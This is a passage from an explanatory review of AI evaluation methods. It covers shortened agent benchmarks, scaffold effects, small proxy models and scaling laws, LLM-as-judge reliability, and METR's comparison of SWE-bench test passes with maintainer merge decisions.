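The rankings stayed accurate, but the predicted scores became much less accurate. The "best" figures are somewhat optimistic, since a tester can't know in advance which selection method will do best. However, the 30–70% rule alone averaged a ρ between 0.90 and 0.98 on each of the seven benchmarks. Random subsets were often nearly as good, but an unlucky one could do much worse. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, ρ for random subsets ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. Choosing only the hardest tasks did worst, with an average ρ of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36.

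The agreement might be weaker in a fresh test, for two reasons. First, the full score includes the tasks in the subset. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, the rule keeps 39 of 89 tasks, so the subset makes up 44% of the full score. Second, both scores come from the same runs. If an agent solves a subset task by luck, both scores rise, and most of the benchmarks had only one attempt per task. A second run of the full benchmark would be a stricter reference.

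### Rankings of agents stronger than any before

Ndzomga's test over time bears on the concern about stronger models but may not settle it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 started with 50 agents in October 2025, and 51 more joined over the next three and a half months, many with new kinds of scaffold. Ndzomga predicted each new agent's result from all the agents submitted before it. With the 30–70% rule, ρ was 0.975 on this benchmark and at least 0.90 on each of the other six.

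This is good evidence for routine use of a leaderboard, but limited evidence about agents that break records. The set of source agents keeps growing, so each prediction only has to extrapolate slightly further than the last one. New submissions also include weak and average agents, and the overall ρ gives no special weight to the strongest. Most pairs of agents on a leaderboard are far apart and easy to rank, so ρ can be very high even if a subset puts the top few in the wrong order.

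The 30–70% rule can fail to distinguish between stronger agents. For example, a benchmark might have 30 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 30 hard ones, and the rule keeps only the medium tasks. Suppose two new agents solve all of the easy and medium tasks, but one also solves 5 hard tasks and the other solves 20. They score 75% and 90% on the full benchmark but tie on the subset. Testers learned almost nothing about earlier agents from the hard tasks, but those tasks account for all of the difference between these two.

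Ndzomga recognises this limit. Large jumps in capability appear as sudden rises in success on the chosen tasks, and can quickly make the selection outdated. The paper recommends then running the full benchmark to confirm the result and perhaps choose new tasks. It also advises against using the shortened test for claims about absolute capability, which safety thresholds usually require.

### How much a shorter test saves

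The largest savings come from benchmarks with thousands of questions. The table compares results from tinyBenchmarks with some from Ndzomga's 30–70% rule. The Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM each combine several tests, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI model to compare answers.

| Benchmark | Full size | Shortened size | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 29,000 questions | 180 | 160 times |
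| MMLU | 14,000 questions | 100 | 140 times |
| HELM | 10,000 questions | 1,000 | 10 times |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 questions | 100 | 8 times |
| USACO (programming) | 307 tasks | 93 | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 tasks | 21 | 2.4 times |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 tasks | 28 | 1.8 times |

The difference is mostly due to the size of the full benchmark. A random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points for a model that gets half of them right, whether the full test has 2,000 questions or 14,000. A benchmark with 50 tasks is too small for a sample of 100, and a random sample of 21 would estimate the full score of an agent that solves half the tasks with a standard error of about 8 points. Careful selection can reduce this error, but 50 tasks contain much less repetition to remove than thousands of questions do.

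Ndzomga estimates a median saving of about $447 per agent across the six benchmarks with cost data, assuming that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks. Cost sometimes falls less than that, as the SWE-bench Verified figures mentioned earlier show. Testers also need full results for some agents before they can choose the tasks. Ndzomga suggests that five to ten agents are enough to start and about fifteen are needed for stable choices. The method is therefore most useful on an active leaderboard with public results for every task. A developer testing only a few agents on a new benchmark might spend more on the setup than the shorter test saves.

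### When the scaffold changes the ranking

A shortened agent benchmark may reproduce the full benchmark's ranking almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to which underlying model is best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They estimated how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between models and how much from particular tasks, scaffolds and chance.

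To measure the effect of scaffolds, they estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which is how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means one scaffold's results do little to predict the other's. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Most of these estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

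Online Mind2Web shows how this differs from the agreement Ndzomga measured. The 30–70% rule kept about a third of its tasks, and agents with an unfamiliar scaffold ranked much the same on those tasks as on the full benchmark (ρ = 0.91). Both rankings are of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, so they don't show how the models would rank with a different scaffold. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

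More tasks would not do much to fix this. In the team's analysis, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts)),

where t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the same for particular scaffolds, and E is everything else. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts) but leaves S/s unchanged.

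For example, suppose M, T and S are all 1 and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64, and even unlimited tasks would only raise it to 0.67. Using 10 tasks and 10 scaffolds instead takes the same 100 runs per model and gives a reliability of 0.81. In the real data, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

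A tester who wants to compare models can often drop tasks with little loss of accuracy and spend the money saved on testing more scaffolds. Someone choosing a finished product will use the scaffold along with the model, so the score should include the scaffold's effect.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks also helps when comparing models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. This nearly sixfold saving is larger than any Ndzomga found on a single benchmark, but it applies only to the overall ranking. The projection also assumes that testers run the models evenly across tasks and scaffolds, whereas the actual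 leaderboard has many gaps.

The team checked its overall estimates of model ability against four benchmarks it had left out of the analysis. Kendall's τ averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the models' leaderboard scores. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison included only 6 to 20 models.

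## Using small AI models to predict large ones

Training a leading language model costs so much that its developer can usually do it only once. Before that run, the developer has to choose the training text, the architecture and many settings. The usual proxy evaluation is to test these choices on a much smaller model trained in the same way.

Developers use small models to rank options and to extrapolate. To rank datasets, for example, they might train a small model on each one and choose the dataset whose model scores best. To extrapolate, they train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how well a much larger model will do.

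A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, therefore needs about a hundredth of the computation.

### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write the most common one as

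L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ.

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The term ζ/p^ι is the loss due to the model's limited size, and η/d^κ is the loss due to limited training text. Both terms shrink towards zero as p and d grow, leaving only the irreducible error, ε. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates ε with the entropy of natural text, which is the text's inherent unpredictability. Researchers estimate ε, ζ, η, ι and κ from the results of small models.

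Suppose ι and κ are both 1/3. Making the model eight times larger then halves the size term, and training it on eight times as much text halves the text term. Doing both halves the gap between L and ε but takes 64 times as much computation.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised this law in 2022 with a study known as Chinchilla. Their fitting method runs a numerical search from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the choice of these starting values as entirely heuristic. The estimates can be fragile. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the law to 240 data points and found values for ε and κ that differed significantly from the published ones.

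Scaling laws have nevertheless predicted loss well over large ranges. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. However, several studies found that a law holds only while the mix of training text stays the same. König and colleagues also stress that small models alone can't show whether a result carries over to large ones, so someone has to train larger models to check.

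### Ranking training data at one size

Magnusson and colleagues did this check for the choice of training data. Earlier researchers had usually trained one large model on the data they preferred, so they never learned whether the rejected data would have been better. For DataDecide, the team trained models on 25 text datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for each combination, which came to 1,050 models and about 820,000 GPU hours.

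The reference ranking is based on accuracy in ten multiple-choice tests, averaged over three full runs per corpus at 1 billion parameters. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of these pairs correctly, using about 2% of the computation needed for a target model. This percentage, called decision accuracy, rose roughly with the logarithm of computation.

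The amount of computation needed for a useful prediction differed greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with about 100,000 times less computation than the targets ranked the corpora fairly well. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, decision accuracy rose clearly above chance only when the proxy was a partly trained copy of the target.

The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating a scaling law for each corpus and then choosing the corpus with the best predicted result. The standard version fits a curve from computation to loss and then an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. None of the eight chose corpora more accurately than ranking them at a single model size with the same computation. The more accurate versions predicted the targets' accuracy to within about 3 points on average, but an error of that size can easily reverse the order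 of two corpora that are 1 point apart.

Extrapolation may have an advantage over ranking corpora at a single small size, because curves fitted to each corpus's results can predict when one will overtake another. A corpus that trails at small sizes may lead by the target size if it improves faster. DataDecide found that trends crossed often, although real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

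The 80% figure applies to a roughly eightfold increase in size, and the target models are far smaller than today's leading ones. A similar check with 25 models as large as the leading ones would be extremely expensive, and no one has published one.

### Why close or noisy scores flip

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) investigates why some tests rank the DataDecide corpora better than others. It defines a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among comparable models, divided by the average score. Noise is the variation in one model's score across its last few checkpoints (copies saved near the end of training), also divided by the average. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on the ARC Challenge test varied over a range of 1.7 points.

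Suppose one corpus is truly 1 point better than another, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The worse corpus will then score higher about 24% of the time. If the true gap is 3 points, this falls to about 2%. A test can therefore pick the worse corpus because its scores are too close together or because they are too noisy. Across the tests, the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to it.

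Accuracy is a particularly poor measure when a small model can solve almost none of the problems. Heineman and colleagues replaced it with bits per byte, which measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A model that fails every problem can still assign some correct answers a higher probability than another model does. The table shows their decision accuracies for predicting the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

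| Test | 150M model, usual score | 150M model, bits per byte | 60M model, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 74.3% | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
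| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Average score over 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% | 68.9% |

The team's formula ranks small and large models by the same measure, so the last two columns show how well small models predict bits per byte in large ones, but developers usually want to predict correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues tested this directly by using the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer to predict the accuracy of large models. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests, but stayed near chance on two mathematics tests. On the mathematics tests, it passed 80% only when the team ranked the large models by probability too.

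Heineman and colleagues also reduced noise without changing the measure. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both small and large models raised decision accuracy for the 30-test average by 2.4 points. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points. Many of the subjects with low ratios contained relatively many mislabelled questions.

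### The learning rate of the small model

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at each model size, which seems the fairest way to compare them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that developers of large models choose a dataset and then tune the settings to suit it. Small models should therefore be used to identify the dataset that will do best after tuning.

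The ranking was most sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In one comparison, models with 125 million parameters did better when trained on a corpus called DCLM than on a version with more of the repeated text removed, but the order reversed at a slightly higher learning rate.

The team explains this with a single training step. Let r be the learning rate. The step changes the loss on validation text, which is text kept out of training, by about

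−ra + r²b/2.

Here a measures how closely the step's direction matches the one that would reduce the validation loss fastest, and b measures the curvature of the loss along the step. Both depend on the training data. Suppose a = 10 and b = 8 for one corpus, and a = 8 and b = 2 for another. With r = 0.1, the loss changes by −0.96 and −0.79, so the first corpus is better, but with r = 1 it changes by −6 and −7, so the second is better.

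At a very low learning rate, the b term almost vanishes, so the ranking depends mainly on a, which reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. Wang and colleagues found that rankings based on this similarity change little as models grow and closely match the rankings after tuning. They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a simple kind of network whose training can be analysed mathematically.

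The experiments covered 23 corpora and more than 20,000 training runs, and the team tuned the large models separately for each corpus. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model when the learning rate was low enough. The team recommends a rate of about 0.00001 to 0.000001. The standard rate for two of the three types is 0.0003.

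These correlations are for validation loss on the Pile, a public text dataset. Rankings by task accuracy generally improved too. The largest models had about 1 billion parameters, as in DataDecide, so the method still needs testing on larger models.

A model trained with such a low learning rate learns much less from the same text, so its loss is a poor estimate of a tuned model's loss. The method gives up accurate loss values to rank corpora better. It also depends heavily on the choice of validation text, since a corpus may rank highly just because it resembles that text.

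### Whether task scores scale predictably

Developers usually care about lower loss only if the model also does better at useful tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and compared scores with validation loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied widely or showed no trend.

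The trends also depended on the experiment. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training corpus looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, the models from one study improved smoothly while those from another didn't. The researchers limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

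Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from training computation C:

−log Q = A/C^α.

The formula −log Q = A/C^α predicts a model's accuracy on a test from C, the computation used to train it. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants fitted for each test. If ten times as much computation halves −log Q, a model that scores 50% will improve to 71% with ten times the computation and to 84% with a hundred times.

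Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted this formula to 12 tests and predicted the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than any in the fit. The average error was about 2 points, but 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while methods that first predicted loss had errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points. They argue that errors in predicting loss carry over into the predicted test results.

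DataDecide found the opposite. Its two single-step versions had average errors of 17 and 42 points. These versions used different formulas with more constants, and the models were smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether direct prediction is better in general.

The optimistic result and the 39% figure are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular tests, used one mix of training text for the main fits, and left out scores less than 5 points above chance. They report that predictions become reliable only above a threshold of computation, which differs between tasks. When they switched to a corpus with little code or mathematics, scores on code and mathematics tasks fell to about chance. A developer who doesn't know whether a task has passed its threshold can't rely on the formula.

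Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of existing models instead of choosing a formula. The network uses the accuracy scores from the first 20% of a model's training run, along with how well that model predicts individual tokens, to forecast the remaining scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar types of model as on familiar ones. Fitted predictors in shortened benchmarks fail in a similar way on stronger models.

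### Tuning small models and extrapolating their loss

Lourie and colleagues (2026) study an earlier step, predicting pretraining loss. Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters, but the team found that much of the problem came from poor tuning. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million, using different numbers of randomly chosen settings at each size.

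| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | Clear law, but poor extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that four random tries include at least one setting this good is 28% at the smaller size and 73% at the larger one. If the small models are badly tuned, a fitted curve will mix the effect of size with the effect of poor settings.

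The extra runs are feasible because the models are so small. The team calculates that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Distant extrapolation is unsafe even with good tuning. Independent fits, each based on 128 runs at four small sizes, agreed near the data but gave widely varying values for the irreducible error, ε. At large sizes the other terms become small, so the predicted loss depends mostly on ε.

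Suppose, for example, that training text grows in proportion to model size, and the loss is 4.0 at 4 million parameters and 3.0 at 32 million. One curve through these points has ε = 2.0, and the loss above ε halves with each eightfold increase in model size. Another has ε = 1.5, and the loss above ε shrinks by 40% with each such increase.

| Parameters | Loss if ε = 2.0 | Loss if ε = 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
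| 4 million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 32 million | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 256 million | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 billion | 2.25 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| 16 billion | 2.13 | 1.82 | 0.30 |

Between the two measured sizes, the curves differ by at most about 0.02, so a third measurement there might not show which curve is right.

The same uncertainty can reverse a comparison between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal signals at a steady scale. With a separate ε for each design, the extrapolated curves eventually showed better results for putting the layers after each block, but with the same ε for both, putting them before each block remained better. The team chose to put them before each block because that design was better at the sizes they tested and easier to tune.

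This paper doesn't overturn the 39% figure, which concerns task scores. It also covers only changes to the model, with the training data held fixed. It relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal. That pattern doesn't hold when the data change, so better tuning of this kind wouldn't be enough for the choices between datasets in DataDecide.

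### Using expert solutions as a proxy

Predicting performance on hard reasoning tasks is especially difficult because small models solve few of them. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) shows that small models' scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, are noisy and can move in the wrong direction. Developers have therefore used proxy models with up to 15 billion parameters.

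Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead give the model a worked solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger AI model. At each token, they record how well the model's predictions match the expert's next token, for example by checking whether that token is among the model's five most likely choices. Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics. The model doesn't have to write its own answer, and it may follow parts of the solution even when it can't solve the problem.

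The team used this method to rank 18 existing models on six difficult reasoning tests. A weighted combination of the metrics reached an average rank correlation of 0.81 on tests left out of the fitting, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on general web text. A developer needs the real scores of some models on other tests to find good weights.

On DataDecide, one metric ranked more than 85% of the corpus pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the target's training computation. Ranking by the small models' test accuracy needed more than 10% to do as well. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing the results. It also used the original multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show that the method can choose training data for difficult reasoning tasks.

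Patel and colleagues also forecast the final scores of a model with 7 billion parameters from checkpoints in the first 6% of its training. Their method's typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on computation, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its error was 6.9 points, while the forecast based on computation was almost exactly right.

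## Replacing human graders with automatic ones

A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but a summary, a piece of medical advice or a computer program can be good in many ways. Grading one properly takes an expert, and experts are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use a language model instead or, for code, a set of automatic tests.

### A language model as judge

A language-model judge is a model that grades the output of another model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes its verdict as

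ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work to be graded and C is whatever else the evaluator supplies, such as the original question, the grading instructions and perhaps a reference answer. The evaluator's software puts all of this into a prompt, and the judge writes a verdict in a fixed format. The software then extracts the verdict and averages the results over many questions.

The judge can either score one answer or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 10 models form 45 pairs and 50 models form 1,225. It also notes that scores for single answers can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge changes.

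An expert who doubts a claim can look it up, redo the calculation or run the program. A basic AI judge only reads its prompt, so a false statement will probably pass if the judge model makes the same mistake. Some newer judges do carry out explicit checks, which takes more computation. Judges are also affected by things an expert would ignore, such as the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, tried only one AI judge and immediately reproduced the biases that earlier researchers had described.

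### A test suite for code

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The second passed before and after, and shows whether the patch has broken anything. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

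These tests run the code, which gives them an advantage over a judge that just reads it, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. They don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care about both because they will have to work with the code for years.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check one particular fix, so a different fix that is just as good can fail them.

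### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench's tests with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. In a small check of this assumption, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only 1 of 27 tasks.

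Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent either. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

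METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from only 47 patches. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%, so it would be large in either case.

Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half of the time.

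| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizon estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Still, GPT-5 ranks second by one standard and ties for last by the other. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Tests can't detect this kind of weakness, and it varies between models, so it distorts comparisons based on tests.

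It is unclear whether the gap is growing from one generation of models to the next. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the trend was reversed. METR calls the results weak evidence of a slower trend in merge rates.

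The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, which means that models may have seen its tasks or solutions during training. Contamination could widen the gap for later models if it helps them pass the tests without making their code easier to maintain.

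### Judges that match experts

Experts disagree, as the maintainers' treatment of the human patches showed, so a fair standard for an automatic judge is how often a second expert would agree with the first. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons that had a clear winner, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gave a similar result in medicine. Physicians wrote specific criteria for replies to health questions, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model then decided whether each reply met each criterion, and it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. The physicians had already done much of the difficult work by deciding what a good reply should contain, so the model only had to answer narrow questions.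 PaperBench also keeps the questions narrow, by dividing the grading of each replicated paper into an average of about 400 criteria.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this standard into a statistical test. They set aside one human annotator at a time and compare how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does at least about as well as the human in at least half of the comparisons. In their experiments, language models could sometimes replace people, depending on the task, the model and the prompt. The test needs only a modest sample of human grades, so an evaluator can run it before relying on a model as a judge for a new kind of task.

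### A judge no better than the model it grades

Even a judge that usually agrees with experts can rank models badly. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and an evaluator uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On those 20 questions, a model scores only when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. Model A's score rises from a true 85% to 95%, while model B's falls from a true 95% to 85%.

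*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge model grades yes-or-no questions, and every model it grades is right wherever the judge is, the ranking reverses completely. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but when Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, supplied the answer key for the ten leading models of July 2024, their ranking was still heavily scrambled. In general, a judge whose marks are right 85% of the time could raise or lower a model's score by as much as 15 percentage points. It could raise one model's score and lower another's, so without more information, only a gap of over 30 points reliably shows which model is better.

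An evaluator can remove this bias by having experts grade a random sample of the answers and correcting for the judge's average error. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem limits how much expert work the judge can then save. It assumes that the expert and the judge both label each answer right or wrong, and that the judge's labels are correct no more often than the model's answers are. Under these assumptions, no unbiased method of combining n expert labels with any number of judge labels is more precise than using 2n expert labels alone.

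The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the experts'. With unlimited judge marks, the best correction makes n expert labels as useful as n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. This equals 2n when ρ² is 1/2, so the remaining step is to show that ρ² can't exceed 1/2.

When a judge is only as accurate as the model it grades, half of its rejections are mistaken. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and the judge marks 900 of the 1,000 correctly. There are then 100 wrong answers and 100 mistaken marks. If the judge approves 30 of the wrong answers, it rejects the other 70, and its remaining 70 mistakes must be rejections of right answers. So 70 of its 140 rejections are mistaken, and the share would still be half if it approved any other number of wrong answers fewer than 100. If the judge is less accurate than the model, more than half of its rejections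 are mistaken.

For marks of this kind, ρ² is the product of two differences:

- the share of right answers that the judge approves, minus the share of wrong answers that it approves
- the share of approved answers that are right, minus the share of rejected answers that are right.

The first difference is at most 1. The second is at most 1/2, because at least half of the rejected answers are right. Therefore ρ² is at most 1/2, as long as the judge's approval is a better sign than its rejection that an answer is right.

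Most judges save less than the limit allows. The next table compares three hypothetical judges that each grade the same 1,000 answers with 90% accuracy.

| Judge's mistakes | ρ² | Value of 100 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers | 0.44 | 180 labels |
| Rejects 50 right answers and approves 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 125 labels |
| Approves all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 100 labels |

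A judge that approves everything adds no information, even if it agrees with experts 90% of the time. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that automatic judges cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. This limit applies to new models that may be better than any available judge, which are the models evaluators most need help with.

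But the theorem compares the model's accuracy at answering with the judge's accuracy at marking, and marking can be easier than answering. If a question has many possible answers, a judge that would answer it wrongly will often still mark the model's wrong answer as wrong, because the judge and the model are unlikely to make the same mistake. A reference answer or a detailed list of criteria can also improve a judge's marking without making the judge better at the task.

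### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key, and nobody can run tests on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models could grade proposals for AI safety research in place of experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

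The benchmark consists of 92 pairs drawn from 50 of these proposals. In each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, picking it in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it in 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time.

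With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 scored barely outside this range. The other 18 models all scored within it, the lowest at about 41%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring above the range would be almost 40%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computation, and rose similarly when it had to score one proposal at a time, which is the other evidence that it did better than guessing.

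The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better established than the ranking of the models. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the 95% interval for the 17-point difference runs from about 4 to 30 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from a few pairs. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies only about a quarter on the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

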